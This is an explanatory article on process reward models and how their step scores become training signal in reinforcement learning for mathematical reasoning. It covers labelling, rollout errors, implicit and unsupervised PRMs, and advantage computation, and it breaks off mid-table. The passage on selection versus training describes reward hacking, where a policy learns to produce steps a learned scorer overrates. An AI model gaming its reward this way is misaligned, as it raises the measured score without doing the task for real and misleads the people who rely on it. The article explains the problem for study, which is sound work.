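# Learned step-by-step rewards in reinforcement learning for chain-of-thought reasoning, and when they become unreliable

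## Rewarding the answer and rewarding the steps

A process reward model (PRM) is a neural network that reads a problem and a partly written solution and scores the latest step. Developers can use it to pick the best of several finished solutions or to provide rewards while a language model learns to reason by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, receives a numerical reward, and becomes slightly more or less likely to write the same thing again. The simplest reward in mathematics comes from checking the final answer, whereas a PRM scores every step. These scores provide much more information, but they come from a learned network that makes mistakes, and training pushes the language model toward whatever the PRM scores highly, including steps it scores highly by mistake.

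Researchers still disagree about whether PRMs are worth the trade-off. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence and found that PRMs often outperform scorers of whole solutions in selection and search, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. A scorer must meet different requirements in reinforcement learning because the results also depend on how its rewards change the model.

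### Steps, policies and answers

Language models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate reasoning before the answer, which researchers call chain of thought. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. To find the numerator, the model calls it x, writes the denominator as 3x − 7, sets x/(3x − 7) equal to 2/5, and cross-multiplies to get 5x = 6x − 14, from which it can conclude that x = 14. Each line of such a solution is a step. This division is a convention, which Lightman and colleagues trained their model to follow, and most work on the subject relies on something like it.

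Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the text. The policy is usually written π(a | s), where s is the problem and everything written so far, and a is what comes next. The continuation a can be a single token (a word or a fragment of one) or a whole step.

For problems with a known answer, a short program can compare the model's final answer with the reference. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* writes the resulting answer reward in the standard way:

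$$R = 1 \text{ if the final answer matches the reference, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Some training runs reward only the correctness of the final answer. The mathematics stage of *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for instance, leaves out even the small formatting bonuses that other recipes include. This approach is appealing because checking an answer takes little compute and requires no second network whose errors the policy could learn to exploit.

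A single reward at the end of a solution gives little information about which steps mattered. Suppose a solution runs to forty lines and goes wrong on line 31. It receives a 0, just as it would if the first line were wrong, and that 0 penalizes the thirty correct lines as much as the incorrect one. This is the credit assignment problem. The model can still learn, because good steps appear more often in successful solutions, but it may need a great many samples to do so. Lightman and colleagues point out that credit assignment is hardest on difficult problems, where most attempts contain an error somewhere and another 0 adds almost no information. Labeling each step shows where the solution first went wrong.

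The answer reward has a blind spot in the other direction too. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, print a solution to a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model's arithmetic gives the right total for two days, 12, but on the way it writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". An answer check gives that solution full marks. (The example is a deliberately bad one, as they say themselves.)

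### From a reward to an update

Between the reward and the change in the policy stand a few quantities. The first is the return, the total reward credited to a step. It consists of the step's own reward plus the rewards that come later:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The symbol γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks a reward for each step it lies in the future, so that a reward k steps away has the weight

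$$w_k = \gamma^k.$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third of its full value. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that language-model training usually sets γ to 1. If only the final answer is rewarded, every step of a solution then has the same return. Step rewards make the returns of early and late steps differ, and the choice of γ starts to matter.

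A return means little without knowing what to expect. If the policy already solves a problem 95 times in 100, one more success is hardly news. Training therefore subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the return that the policy would get on average from the same point:

$$b(s_t) \approx \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t].$$

What remains is the advantage:

$$A_t = G_t - b(s_t).$$

The update then moves the policy's parameters θ in proportion to the advantage, along the direction that makes the chosen step more probable:

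$$\Delta\theta \propto A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

A positive advantage makes the step more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Lambert explains that subtracting a baseline removes a good deal of noise and leaves the average update unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the step being evaluated. A step can therefore earn a positive reward and still become less likely if its return is below the baseline.

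Many training recipes also charge the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a solution y to a problem x it changes the reward to

$$R' = R - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model and β sets the price of drift. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, call the penalty crucial when the reward comes from a learned model, because without it the policy's text loses coherence. Reasoning runs that reward checked answers now often drop it, according to Lambert, and *Reasoning Curriculum* drops it to encourage exploration. A likely reason is that an exact check leaves less to guard against. Swap the check for a PRM and the original motive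 for the penalty comes back.

### Three algorithms and their baselines

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) for simulated robots and video games. PPO usually gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the return from each point in the text. It also limits the size of each update. Once an action's probability has moved more than a set margin (20%, say) in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further no longer improves the objective.

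*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the critic. GRPO samples a group of solutions to the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each solution's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on update size but adds the KL penalty as a separate term in the objective, whereas PPO implementations usually subtract it from the reward.

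REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) also samples several solutions per problem, but it compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the others. Excluding a solution's own reward from its baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. Like GRPO, RLOO saves memory by not using a critic, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists among its advantages over PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO outperformed PPO at learning from human preferences, though they tested dialogue and summarization, not mathematics.

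Suppose the policy writes four solutions and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Under GRPO, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives the right solution an advantage of roughly +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Under RLOO, the right solution gets 1 − 0 = +1 and each wrong one gets 0 − 1/3, or about −0.33. Both methods assign a solution's advantage to every token in it. Under GRPO, a mistake that a later line corrects gets +1.73, and a good opening to a failed attempt gets −0.58. If all four solutions are wrong, or all are right, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem, so *Reasoning Curriculum* filters out such groups.

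PPO is a partial exception. Its critic makes a separate prediction at every token, so it can in principle detect where a solution went wrong even when the only reward comes at the end. *DeepSeekMath* objects on practical grounds that a critic may be hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last one is rewarded, and that it is typically about as large as the policy. Step rewards address the same problem by giving the algorithm feedback before the solution ends.

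### Two early experiments

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of feedback on steps with feedback on answers, using a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose written reasoning contains a mistake, as judged by human raters.

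The two kinds of feedback led to nearly the same final-answer error, with 23.5% for a model that learned only from whether its final answers were right and 22.3% for a model that imitated human-written solutions. Their reasoning differed more, with a trace error of 19.8% for the first model and 11.4% for the second. In this comparison, "feedback on steps" meant copying worked solutions, and no PRM was involved.

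Human annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 model-written solutions, and the PRM learned from those marks to judge whether the steps so far were correct. Uesato and colleagues used it to rerank finished solutions and also to train the policy, by a simpler method than the updates above. At each point the policy proposed 96 candidate steps, the PRM selected the highest-scoring one, and the policy then learned to imitate the solutions built this way. With reranking at test time, the resulting model had 12.9% final-answer error and 3.8% trace error. A scorer trained only on final answers did just as well in place of the PRM, with errors of 12.7% and 3.4%, apparently because it had learned to check steps without step labels. Its scores matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues warn that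 this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to good answers.

Reranking improves all of these figures because a scorer filters out some of the policy's wrong answers. When the policy had a single greedy attempt, always taking the most probable next token, training against the PRM reduced final-answer error from 41.1% to 34.4%, and training on plain answer checks reduced it to 35.0%. So in the first test of a PRM as a source of training signal, its advantage over an answer check was 0.6 points on the policy's unaided answers. This result doesn't support step rewards, but it is only weak evidence against them because the PRM was trained on just 1,560 labelled solutions.

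The following year, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison of scorers with far more data and harder problems. Their PRM, built on GPT-4, was trained on about 800,000 human step labels on competition mathematics. It scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. Choosing the top-scored solution from a large pool solved 78.2% of a 500-problem test set, and the PRM's lead over both majority voting and an answer-trained scorer grew with the size of the pool. On recent exam questions, with 100 candidate solutions per question, the PRM's choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained scorer and 61.3% for majority voting. The large scorers were trained on different sets of solutions, which makes the comparison less clear, but the PRM also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data.

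All of these results come from selecting among solutions written by one fixed model. Lightman and colleagues did not try to improve that model with reinforcement learning, which they call "a natural next step".

### Why selection is the easier test

To select from a pool of solutions, a scorer only has to rank a good one first. Adding a constant to every solution's score, or halving every score, does not change the choice. In training, however, adding a constant to every step reward changes the returns, and changes them more for long solutions than for short ones. Selection also reduces each solution to a single score, so a misjudged step often does no harm as long as the total still ranks well. In training, the misjudged step can directly affect an update.

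The larger difference is that in selection, the solutions come from a model that the scorer has never influenced. The scorer may misjudge some unusual solutions, but this matters only if one of them is among the candidates, and a flaw that shows up once in a million solutions will rarely appear in a pool of two thousand. Training removes that protection because if an odd kind of step gets an undeserved high score even once, the update makes it more likely, so the next batch contains more of it and the scorer rewards it again.

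Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at the task it was meant to measure. For example, if a bus company pays drivers a bonus for reaching the terminus on time, some drivers will skip stops where people are waiting, which improves punctuality but makes the service worse. This can happen without anyone intending harm. A language model in training can do the same without having any intentions, as long as some useless behaviour raises its reward.

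Scorers have improved a great deal since 2023, but Liu and colleagues caution that high accuracy on fixed test sets may not predict how a scorer performs in reinforcement learning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters reaches an average F1 of 85.2 (a combined measure of accuracy, out of 100) on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in written solutions, ahead of a specialized PRM with 72 billion. But those solutions were written in advance, not by a policy trained to raise its score from that model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that as the policy changes, the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise it. One version of its method therefore keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest solutions, with a tenth of the older data mixed in.

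## How a model learns to score a step

Developers build a PRM by training an ordinary language model to score steps, using labeled examples, so its scores can reflect only what those labels measure. The labels come from human markers, other language models, and programs that complete a partial solution many times, and these sources often disagree about the same step.

### The loss and the read-out

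Suppose each step i of a K-step solution has a label y_i, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and the PRM gives the step a score r_i between 0 and 1. Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, as in the work of Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big[\, y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \,\big].$$

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the step is labelled good (1) and 2.30 if it is labelled bad (0), so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. When the PRM cannot distinguish between the steps in a group, the score that minimises the loss is the share of them labelled good, which is 0.7 if 70% are. The score is therefore an estimate of the probability that a step is good under the labelling rule.

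The model scores a step at the step's last token, where it has processed the whole step and nothing after it. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues predicts a single label token at that point, so one pass over a solution scores every step. Wang and colleagues reserved two tokens for the label, one for "has potential" and one for "no potential". The scorer in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) takes one step per prompt and uses the probability of the positive label word, out of two, as the score. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the layer that predicts tokens with a small network that outputs a number.

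### Marking by hand

Lightman and colleagues published their human labels as PRM800K, a dataset that researchers were still using in 2026. Labellers marked steps as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in its place and easy to verify. A positive step also moves the solution forward. Any other step is negative. Labellers knew the final answer but saw no worked solution, which might have biased them toward one route. For most of the project they stopped at the first negative step, which saved money and spared them from deciding what "correct" means for a step that builds on a mistake.

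The researchers mostly showed the labellers solutions with wrong answers that the current PRM had scored highly, since the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a simulation where a large PRM stood in for the human labellers, a label on a solution chosen this way was about as useful for training as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. This selection also skewed the dataset towards wrong answers, and only 13.2% of the solutions in the main phase of collection ended in a right answer.

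Whether neutral steps counted as positive or negative made little difference when choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues counted them as positive, and counting them as negative would have lowered their headline result only from 78.2% to 77.4%. The choice may matter a good deal when training a policy, because if neutral steps count as positive, a step that goes nowhere gets the same reward as one that solves the problem. Such steps appeared in an early phase, when labellers extended solutions one step at a time and some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that made "frustratingly slow progress".

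Other rubrics define a good step differently. In *VersaPRM* (2025), a step can be GOOD even if it heads in the wrong direction, provided the approach is logical, while a correct but redundant step is only OK. A step that takes extensive effort to verify is BAD, even if it is true. The labelling instructions therefore determine what counts as a good step, and people also differ in how they apply them. To join the PRM800K project, labellers had to match the researchers' marks on at least 75% of the screening questions.

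### Labels from rollouts

Wang and colleagues replaced hand-marking with a procedure that needs only problems with known answers. It cuts a solution off after some step and has a language model, the completer, finish it N times. Each completion is a rollout, and a program checks its final answer. If k of the N rollouts are right, the step gets one of two labels:

$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{k}{N}.$$

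They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, with N = 8. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly because these were convenient to use in a standard language-model pipeline.

The procedure costs less than human labour but takes a lot of compute, because a ten-step solution needs 80 completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces that number with OmegaPRM, an algorithm that uses binary search to find the first error. It cuts the solution in the middle and runs the rollouts from there. If any rollout succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise it moves to the first. With 8 rollouts per cut, a 16-step solution takes about 32 completions instead of 128. However, one misleading result at the midpoint sends the search into the wrong half.

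OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree, so that later searches can start from partial solutions it has already explored. It prioritizes wrong-answer rollouts that start from a promising partial solution, on the theory that these contain mistakes the model should have been able to avoid. Luo and colleagues got 15 million labels this way and trained on 1.5 million of them. Labelling every step in turn gave 200,000 labels with the same compute.

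### Correctness and success

A human marker and a set of rollouts answer different questions. Write x for the problem and y₁, …, y_t for the steps so far. A correctness scorer estimates

$$c_t = P(\text{step } t \text{ contains no error} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t),$$

while a success scorer estimates

$$v_t = P(\text{the final answer is right} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t, \text{ a given completer finishes the solution}).$$

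The second definition depends on the completer, so the same step can have a different success score for each model that continues from it.

In the earlier fraction problem, the solution has reached 5x = 2(3x − 7). The numbers below are invented to illustrate how the two scores can differ at this point.

| Next step | Correctness | Success, weak completer | Success, strong completer |
|---|---|---|---|
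| 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| "Recall that x is the numerator." | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The reminder about x is true but doesn't help solve the problem. A correctness scorer gives it nearly full marks, while a success scorer gives it the chance of success the solution already had. On a problem that the completer almost never solves, that score could be 0.05 even though the sentence is correct. The last row has a plain algebra mistake, which a strong completer often corrects, so a success scorer based on that completer still gives the step 0.60.

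Zhang and colleagues argue that a PRM ought to measure correctness, and that developers who train on rollouts are instead building a "value model", which scores the chance of success. The difference also affects how to combine step scores. Multiplying makes sense for correctness scores, because ten independent steps that are each 80% likely to be correct have only an 11% chance of all being correct. Ten success scores of 0.8 are all estimates that the same solution will succeed, so its chance of success is still 80%. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that PRMs trained on rollouts select better when only the last step's score counts, whereas the product or the minimum works better for PRMs trained on human or model judgements.

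Developers sometimes use one kind of score as though it were the other. Cinquin and Pleiss (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, used the PRM that accompanies Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to decide which partial solutions to extend, which calls for a score that estimates the chance of success. On 23 problems, the PRM's scores approximated that chance poorly and became less reliable deeper into the solution. The search did no better than picking the best of several finished solutions, and it used more computation.

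### How often rollout labels are wrong

If rollouts from a prefix (the problem and the steps so far) succeed with probability p, the chance of a hard label of 1 is

$$P(y^{\text{hard}} = 1) = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With 8 rollouts, the rule can mislabel a prefix more often than not. If a prefix contains an error but the problem is easy enough that the completer recovers 10% of the time, at least one rollout succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57, and the rule labels the flawed prefix correct. If a prefix is sound but the problem is so hard that the completer succeeds only 5% of the time, all 8 rollouts fail with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, and the rule labels the sound prefix wrong.

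Using more rollouts makes a sound prefix less likely to be marked wrong, but a flawed one more likely to be marked correct. With 64 rollouts, the sound prefix is labeled correct 96% of the time and the flawed one 99.9% of the time. Soft labels don't measure correctness either. They average 0.10 for the flawed prefix and 0.05 for the sound one, so the flawed prefix scores higher. Both averages are exactly right as estimates of success, but they mix the quality of the step with the difficulty of the problem.

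Wang and colleagues labeled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand and compared their labels with the automatic ones. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86% accurate with 4 rollouts and less accurate with more, and Wang and colleagues attributed the decline to false positives. Luo and colleagues tried to limit both false positives and false negatives by running 32 rollouts on every problem and discarding problems with no right answers or no wrong ones, but this keeps problems that the model solves only once in 32 attempts.

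*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies rollout labels to software testing and reports that human checkers corrected 46 of 450 labels, or about 10%. A PRM can average out errors at that rate if they are random. But rollouts tend to score sound steps on hard problems too low and flawed steps on easy problems too high, and a PRM can learn this pattern.

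### Comparing the sources

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, first built a PRM from rollouts, the usual method, but were disappointed with it. They then trained PRMs on labels from different sources and compared them on two tests. One source was a language-model judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model asked to identify the wrong steps in a solution. The first test, ProcessBench, measures how well a PRM finds errors. Its F1 score combines how often the PRM finds the exact first error in a flawed solution with how often it passes one with no errors. The second test was choosing the best of eight solutions.

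| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (their own data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human markers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Overall, human labels gave the best error-finder with the least data, but the ranking varied with problem difficulty. On grade-school problems, the PRM trained on the larger rollout set was the best of the four, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH's olympiad-level problems, its F1 fell to 19.8, against 44.3 for the human-label PRM. It also passed only 54.4% of the sound solutions to these problems, while the human-label PRM passed 86.3%. One would expect this if the completer had failed from many sound prefixes and the PRM had learned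 to give them low scores.

Best-of-8 selection nearly reverses the order. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that selection checks only the final answer, so it favours PRMs that tolerate flawed reasoning when the answer happens to be correct. Among ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd labels caught the error in 3.8% on average, and the one trained on human labels in 38.2%. The explanation is plausible, but the best-of-8 scores differ by less than two points and none beats majority voting (66.2%), so the test may not be sensitive enough to rank these PRMs.

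Their remedy was a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge place the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 examples survived. Training on those gave a much better error-finder than training on all the rollout labels, and roughly matched the judge's labels with less than half the data. Agreement is informative here because the two sources tend to fail for different reasons, as a judge can recognize a sound step on a problem that the completer can't finish. The filter presumably discards a lot of hard problems, where rollouts are least trustworthy, though Zhang and colleagues don't report that breakdown. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on a larger filtered set reached an F1 of 73.5, well above the 61.2 of the judge that had helped to label its data. (Newer models have since passed both.)

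They also tested how many rollouts must succeed before a step counts as correct. Requiring more than one made the PRM worse on both tests, probably because stricter rules reject more sound steps. If each rollout from a sound prefix has an even chance of success, all 8 fail only 0.4% of the time, but a rule requiring five successes would mark the step as incorrect 64% of the time.

The choice between hard and soft labels is less settled. Luo and colleagues got 70.1% accuracy on individual steps with soft labels and 63.3% with hard ones. Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference on unfiltered data and a large advantage for hard labels after filtering. One possible reason is that a soft label of 0.6 for a sound step is useful when the hard label might be wrong, but harmful when an independent check has confirmed the hard label. If so, soft labels should have done better before filtering,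 but Zhang and colleagues didn't see that.

Judges can also be unreliable on some kinds of steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter model to label steps in tasks where a language model searches for documents and answers questions. Human checkers agreed with 84% of its labels. A second audit, by a frontier model, measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that give an answer and 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to say whether the step added useful new information. Only 10% of the audited steps were reasoning steps, so the 0.12 is a rough estimate. Still, it suggests that models agree far less about whether a reasoning step is useful than about whether an answer is right.

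Step labels are open to dispute even when they come from a formal proof checker. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and marks the step incorrect if the translation fails. One sound step, which used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, was labeled an error because the translation named the theorem in a form that the Lean library didn't accept. *LeanPRM* also labels a true step as an error if nothing so far justifies it, whereas ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the solution's validity. Over three checkpoints of one training run, the number of solutions in which the scorer flagged an error earlier than ProcessBench did rose from 158 to 379. The different labeling conventions may explain the rise, but nobody has yet audited those early flags.

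### Step scores from answer labels alone

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, found a way to get step scores without labelling any steps. Their scorer is a language model, π_φ, separate from the policy. It learns only from whether whole solutions reach the right answer, but its score for a solution y has a special form:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

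Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model that π_φ started from, and β is a constant, which they set to 0.05. (The dependence on the problem x is left out to keep the formulas short.) The ratio has the same form as the KL penalty, with a different purpose. In one version of the method, training applies the cross-entropy loss to whole solutions. With l = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and σ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the loss is

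$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\, l \log \sigma(r(y)) + (1-l) \log(1-\sigma(r(y))) \,\big].$$

So π_φ learns to make right solutions more probable than π_ref does, and wrong ones less probable.

A language model's probability for a solution is the product of its probabilities for the successive steps. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and r(y) splits into one term per step:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

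This is the step score of the implicit PRM. If π_φ assigns a step twice the probability that π_ref does, the score is 0.05 × log 2 ≈ 0.035, and if it assigns half the probability, the score is −0.035. Unlike an ordinary PRM's probability, the score has no upper or lower limit.

So far this only divides a total into parts, and many such divisions would be meaningless. The argument for this one concerns the running total q_t = r₁ + … + r_t. Suppose π_ref finishes the solution from step t in every way it can, with z standing for the rest of the text. The average of e^{r(y)/β} over those endings is

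$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right] = \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})} \sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t})\, \frac{\pi_\phi(z \mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t})}.$$

Inside the sum π_ref cancels, which leaves the probabilities that π_φ gives to all possible endings, and these add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives

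$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right].$$

The running total q_t is therefore an average of the final scores that the solution could still get, weighted toward the high ones, and r_t is the change in that average caused by step t. q_t approaches the plain average when β is large, like a soft rollout label, and the highest score still possible when β is small, like a hard label. Yuan and colleagues argue that intermediate values of β should avoid the worst errors of both.

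The identity holds for any two language models, including untrained ones. It ensures only that the step scores agree with the scorer's ratings of finished solutions, and the accuracy of those ratings depends on training.

Yuan and colleagues used the scores to select among three models' solutions to competition mathematics problems. The best version of the implicit PRM, trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions, averaged 50.4% accuracy. The cross-entropy version averaged 48.4%. A PRM built by the Math-Shepherd recipe averaged 47.8% and used almost 39 times as much compute as the cross-entropy version. The starting model reached 45.8% with its own log-probabilities as scores and no reward training, so the training added only 4.6 points even in the best version. Adding Math-Shepherd step labels brought no further gain. The method looks weaker at finding errors, which is a harder test of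 the individual step scores. Zhang and colleagues tested two published implicit PRMs on ProcessBench, and both had an F1 of about 31.

The great practical attraction is that answer labels are nearly free, which makes it feasible to keep updating the scorer while the policy trains.

### Learning without any labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, dispense with answer labels too. Their method, uPRM, relies on the fact that a language model already has some ability to tell good steps from bad ones. They write a plus sign after each step up to some point and a minus sign after the next, and then read off the probabilities that a language model gives to those signs. If p_t⁺ and p_t⁻ are the probabilities of the two signs after step t, scaled to add up to 1, the plausibility of a first error at step j is

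$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+.$$

For a three-step solution with plus probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the probability that the first error occurs at step 1 is 0.1, at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50. The probability of no error is about 0.22.

Scoring solutions one at a time like this is another form of judging. Gadetsky and colleagues' new idea is to string many solutions together, with proposed marks, and score them jointly. The earlier marked solutions serve as examples for the later ones, so a set of marks gets a high score if it is plausible as a whole. A set can also score well simply by putting the first error at the same position in every solution, so they had to add a correction against this.

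The PRM is a lightly modified copy of the same language model, with its score read from a special token after each step. During training, it predicts error positions for a batch of solutions, and reinforcement learning rewards sets of predictions with a high joint score. A bonus for varied predictions keeps it from converging too early on one pattern. After training, it scores each solution separately, like any other PRM.

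Gadetsky and colleagues trained it on the PRM800K solutions with the human marks removed. On ProcessBench it beat the one-at-a-time judge on all four sets of problems, with the largest gains on the hardest (39.8 against 26.6 on Omni-MATH). They acknowledge that its average F1 of about 48 is still well below that of the best supervised PRMs. In best-of-8 selection it scored 60.1%, compared with 60.0% for an otherwise identical PRM trained with the human marks. As a reward in reinforcement learning, it was more robust than that supervised PRM.

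All of the method's information about right and wrong comes from one language model, whereas human marks and checked answers come from outside the model. If the model consistently scores a certain kind of error as correct, nothing in the training can fix that.

### Scorers that write out a check

The PRMs described so far are discriminative, which means they turn a step into a number without writing anything. A generative PRM, such as the one in *R-PRM* (2025), first writes a critique of the step, for instance by redoing the calculation, and then gives a verdict. The reward can be the verdict or the probability the model assigns to the word "correct" when it gives the verdict.

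Writing out reasoning before scoring a step helps for the same reason chain of thought helps in solving problems. A discriminative PRM must catch a slip in a long multiplication in a single pass through the network, while a generative one can redo the multiplication. Liu and colleagues report that generative reward models typically outperform discriminative ones built on the same base model, mostly in selection and search. They also find that a model's skill as a generative scorer closely tracks its reasoning ability, at least in mathematics and code. Discriminative scorers have particular trouble with problems unlike those they were trained on.

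The ProcessBench results of Zhang and colleagues include some prompted models that reason at length before giving a verdict. OpenAI's o1-mini reached an F1 of 87.9, against 61.9 for GPT-4o, which does not reason at length. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, reached 71.5, against 61.2 for the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. These models differ in other ways too, so the gaps aren't due to longer reasoning alone. QwQ also rejected many error-free solutions, which would be a problem if its verdicts were used as rewards. On olympiad problems, it found far more of the real errors than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did, but it accepted only 54.6% of the error-free solutions, compared with 92.6% for the larger model.

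Writing out a check for each step is slower. If each check takes 200 tokens, a forty-line solution needs 8,000 tokens of checking, whereas a discriminative PRM needs one pass over the text. Reinforcement learning requires this checking for every solution the policy samples throughout training.

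## From step scores to discounted credit

A PRM's scores affect the policy only after a training algorithm turns them into advantages. The algorithm weights the scores, adds the scores of later steps to those of earlier ones, and subtracts a baseline. This can give a bad step positive credit or a good step negative credit, even if the PRM scored the steps correctly.

### One solution, from scores to returns

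Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, write the objective for training on step rewards and checked answers together as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k + R - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here r_k is the step reward for step k of a K-step solution y, R is the answer reward, and the last term is the KL penalty. The weight α sets how much the step rewards count relative to the answer reward. In the simplest version, the step reward is the PRM's score, unchanged.

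Training starts with a sampled solution, which software splits into steps using rules, a required output format or special marker tokens. The PRM then scores each step.

The policy chooses tokens, so the developers have to decide which tokens receive the reward for a step. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao et al., 2025) puts it on the step's last token and gives the others 0. The answer reward goes on the last token of the whole solution. Earlier tokens still get credit, because a token's return includes every reward from that point on. *PAMT* (Ye, Fu et al., 2026), which trains models to translate, divides each step's reward evenly among its tokens. For example, a ten-token step might have a reward of 0.3 and be followed by a final step with a reward of 0.6. Without discounting, last-token placement gives all ten tokens a return of 0.9, while even division gives the first token 0.9 and the tenth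 0.63. Either way, the step adds 0.3 to the total reward. If every token received the full 0.3, the step would add 3, and the policy could increase its total reward by writing longer steps.

Now suppose a four-step solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. Leave out the answer reward for the moment and set α to 1. The return, the discounted sum of a step's own reward and the later ones, is easiest to compute backward from the end:

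$$G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}.$$

With γ = 0.9, the last step's return is 0.6, the third step's is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.84, the second step's is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.84 = 1.556, and the first step's is 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.556 ≈ 2.30.

| Step | Step reward | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.56 |
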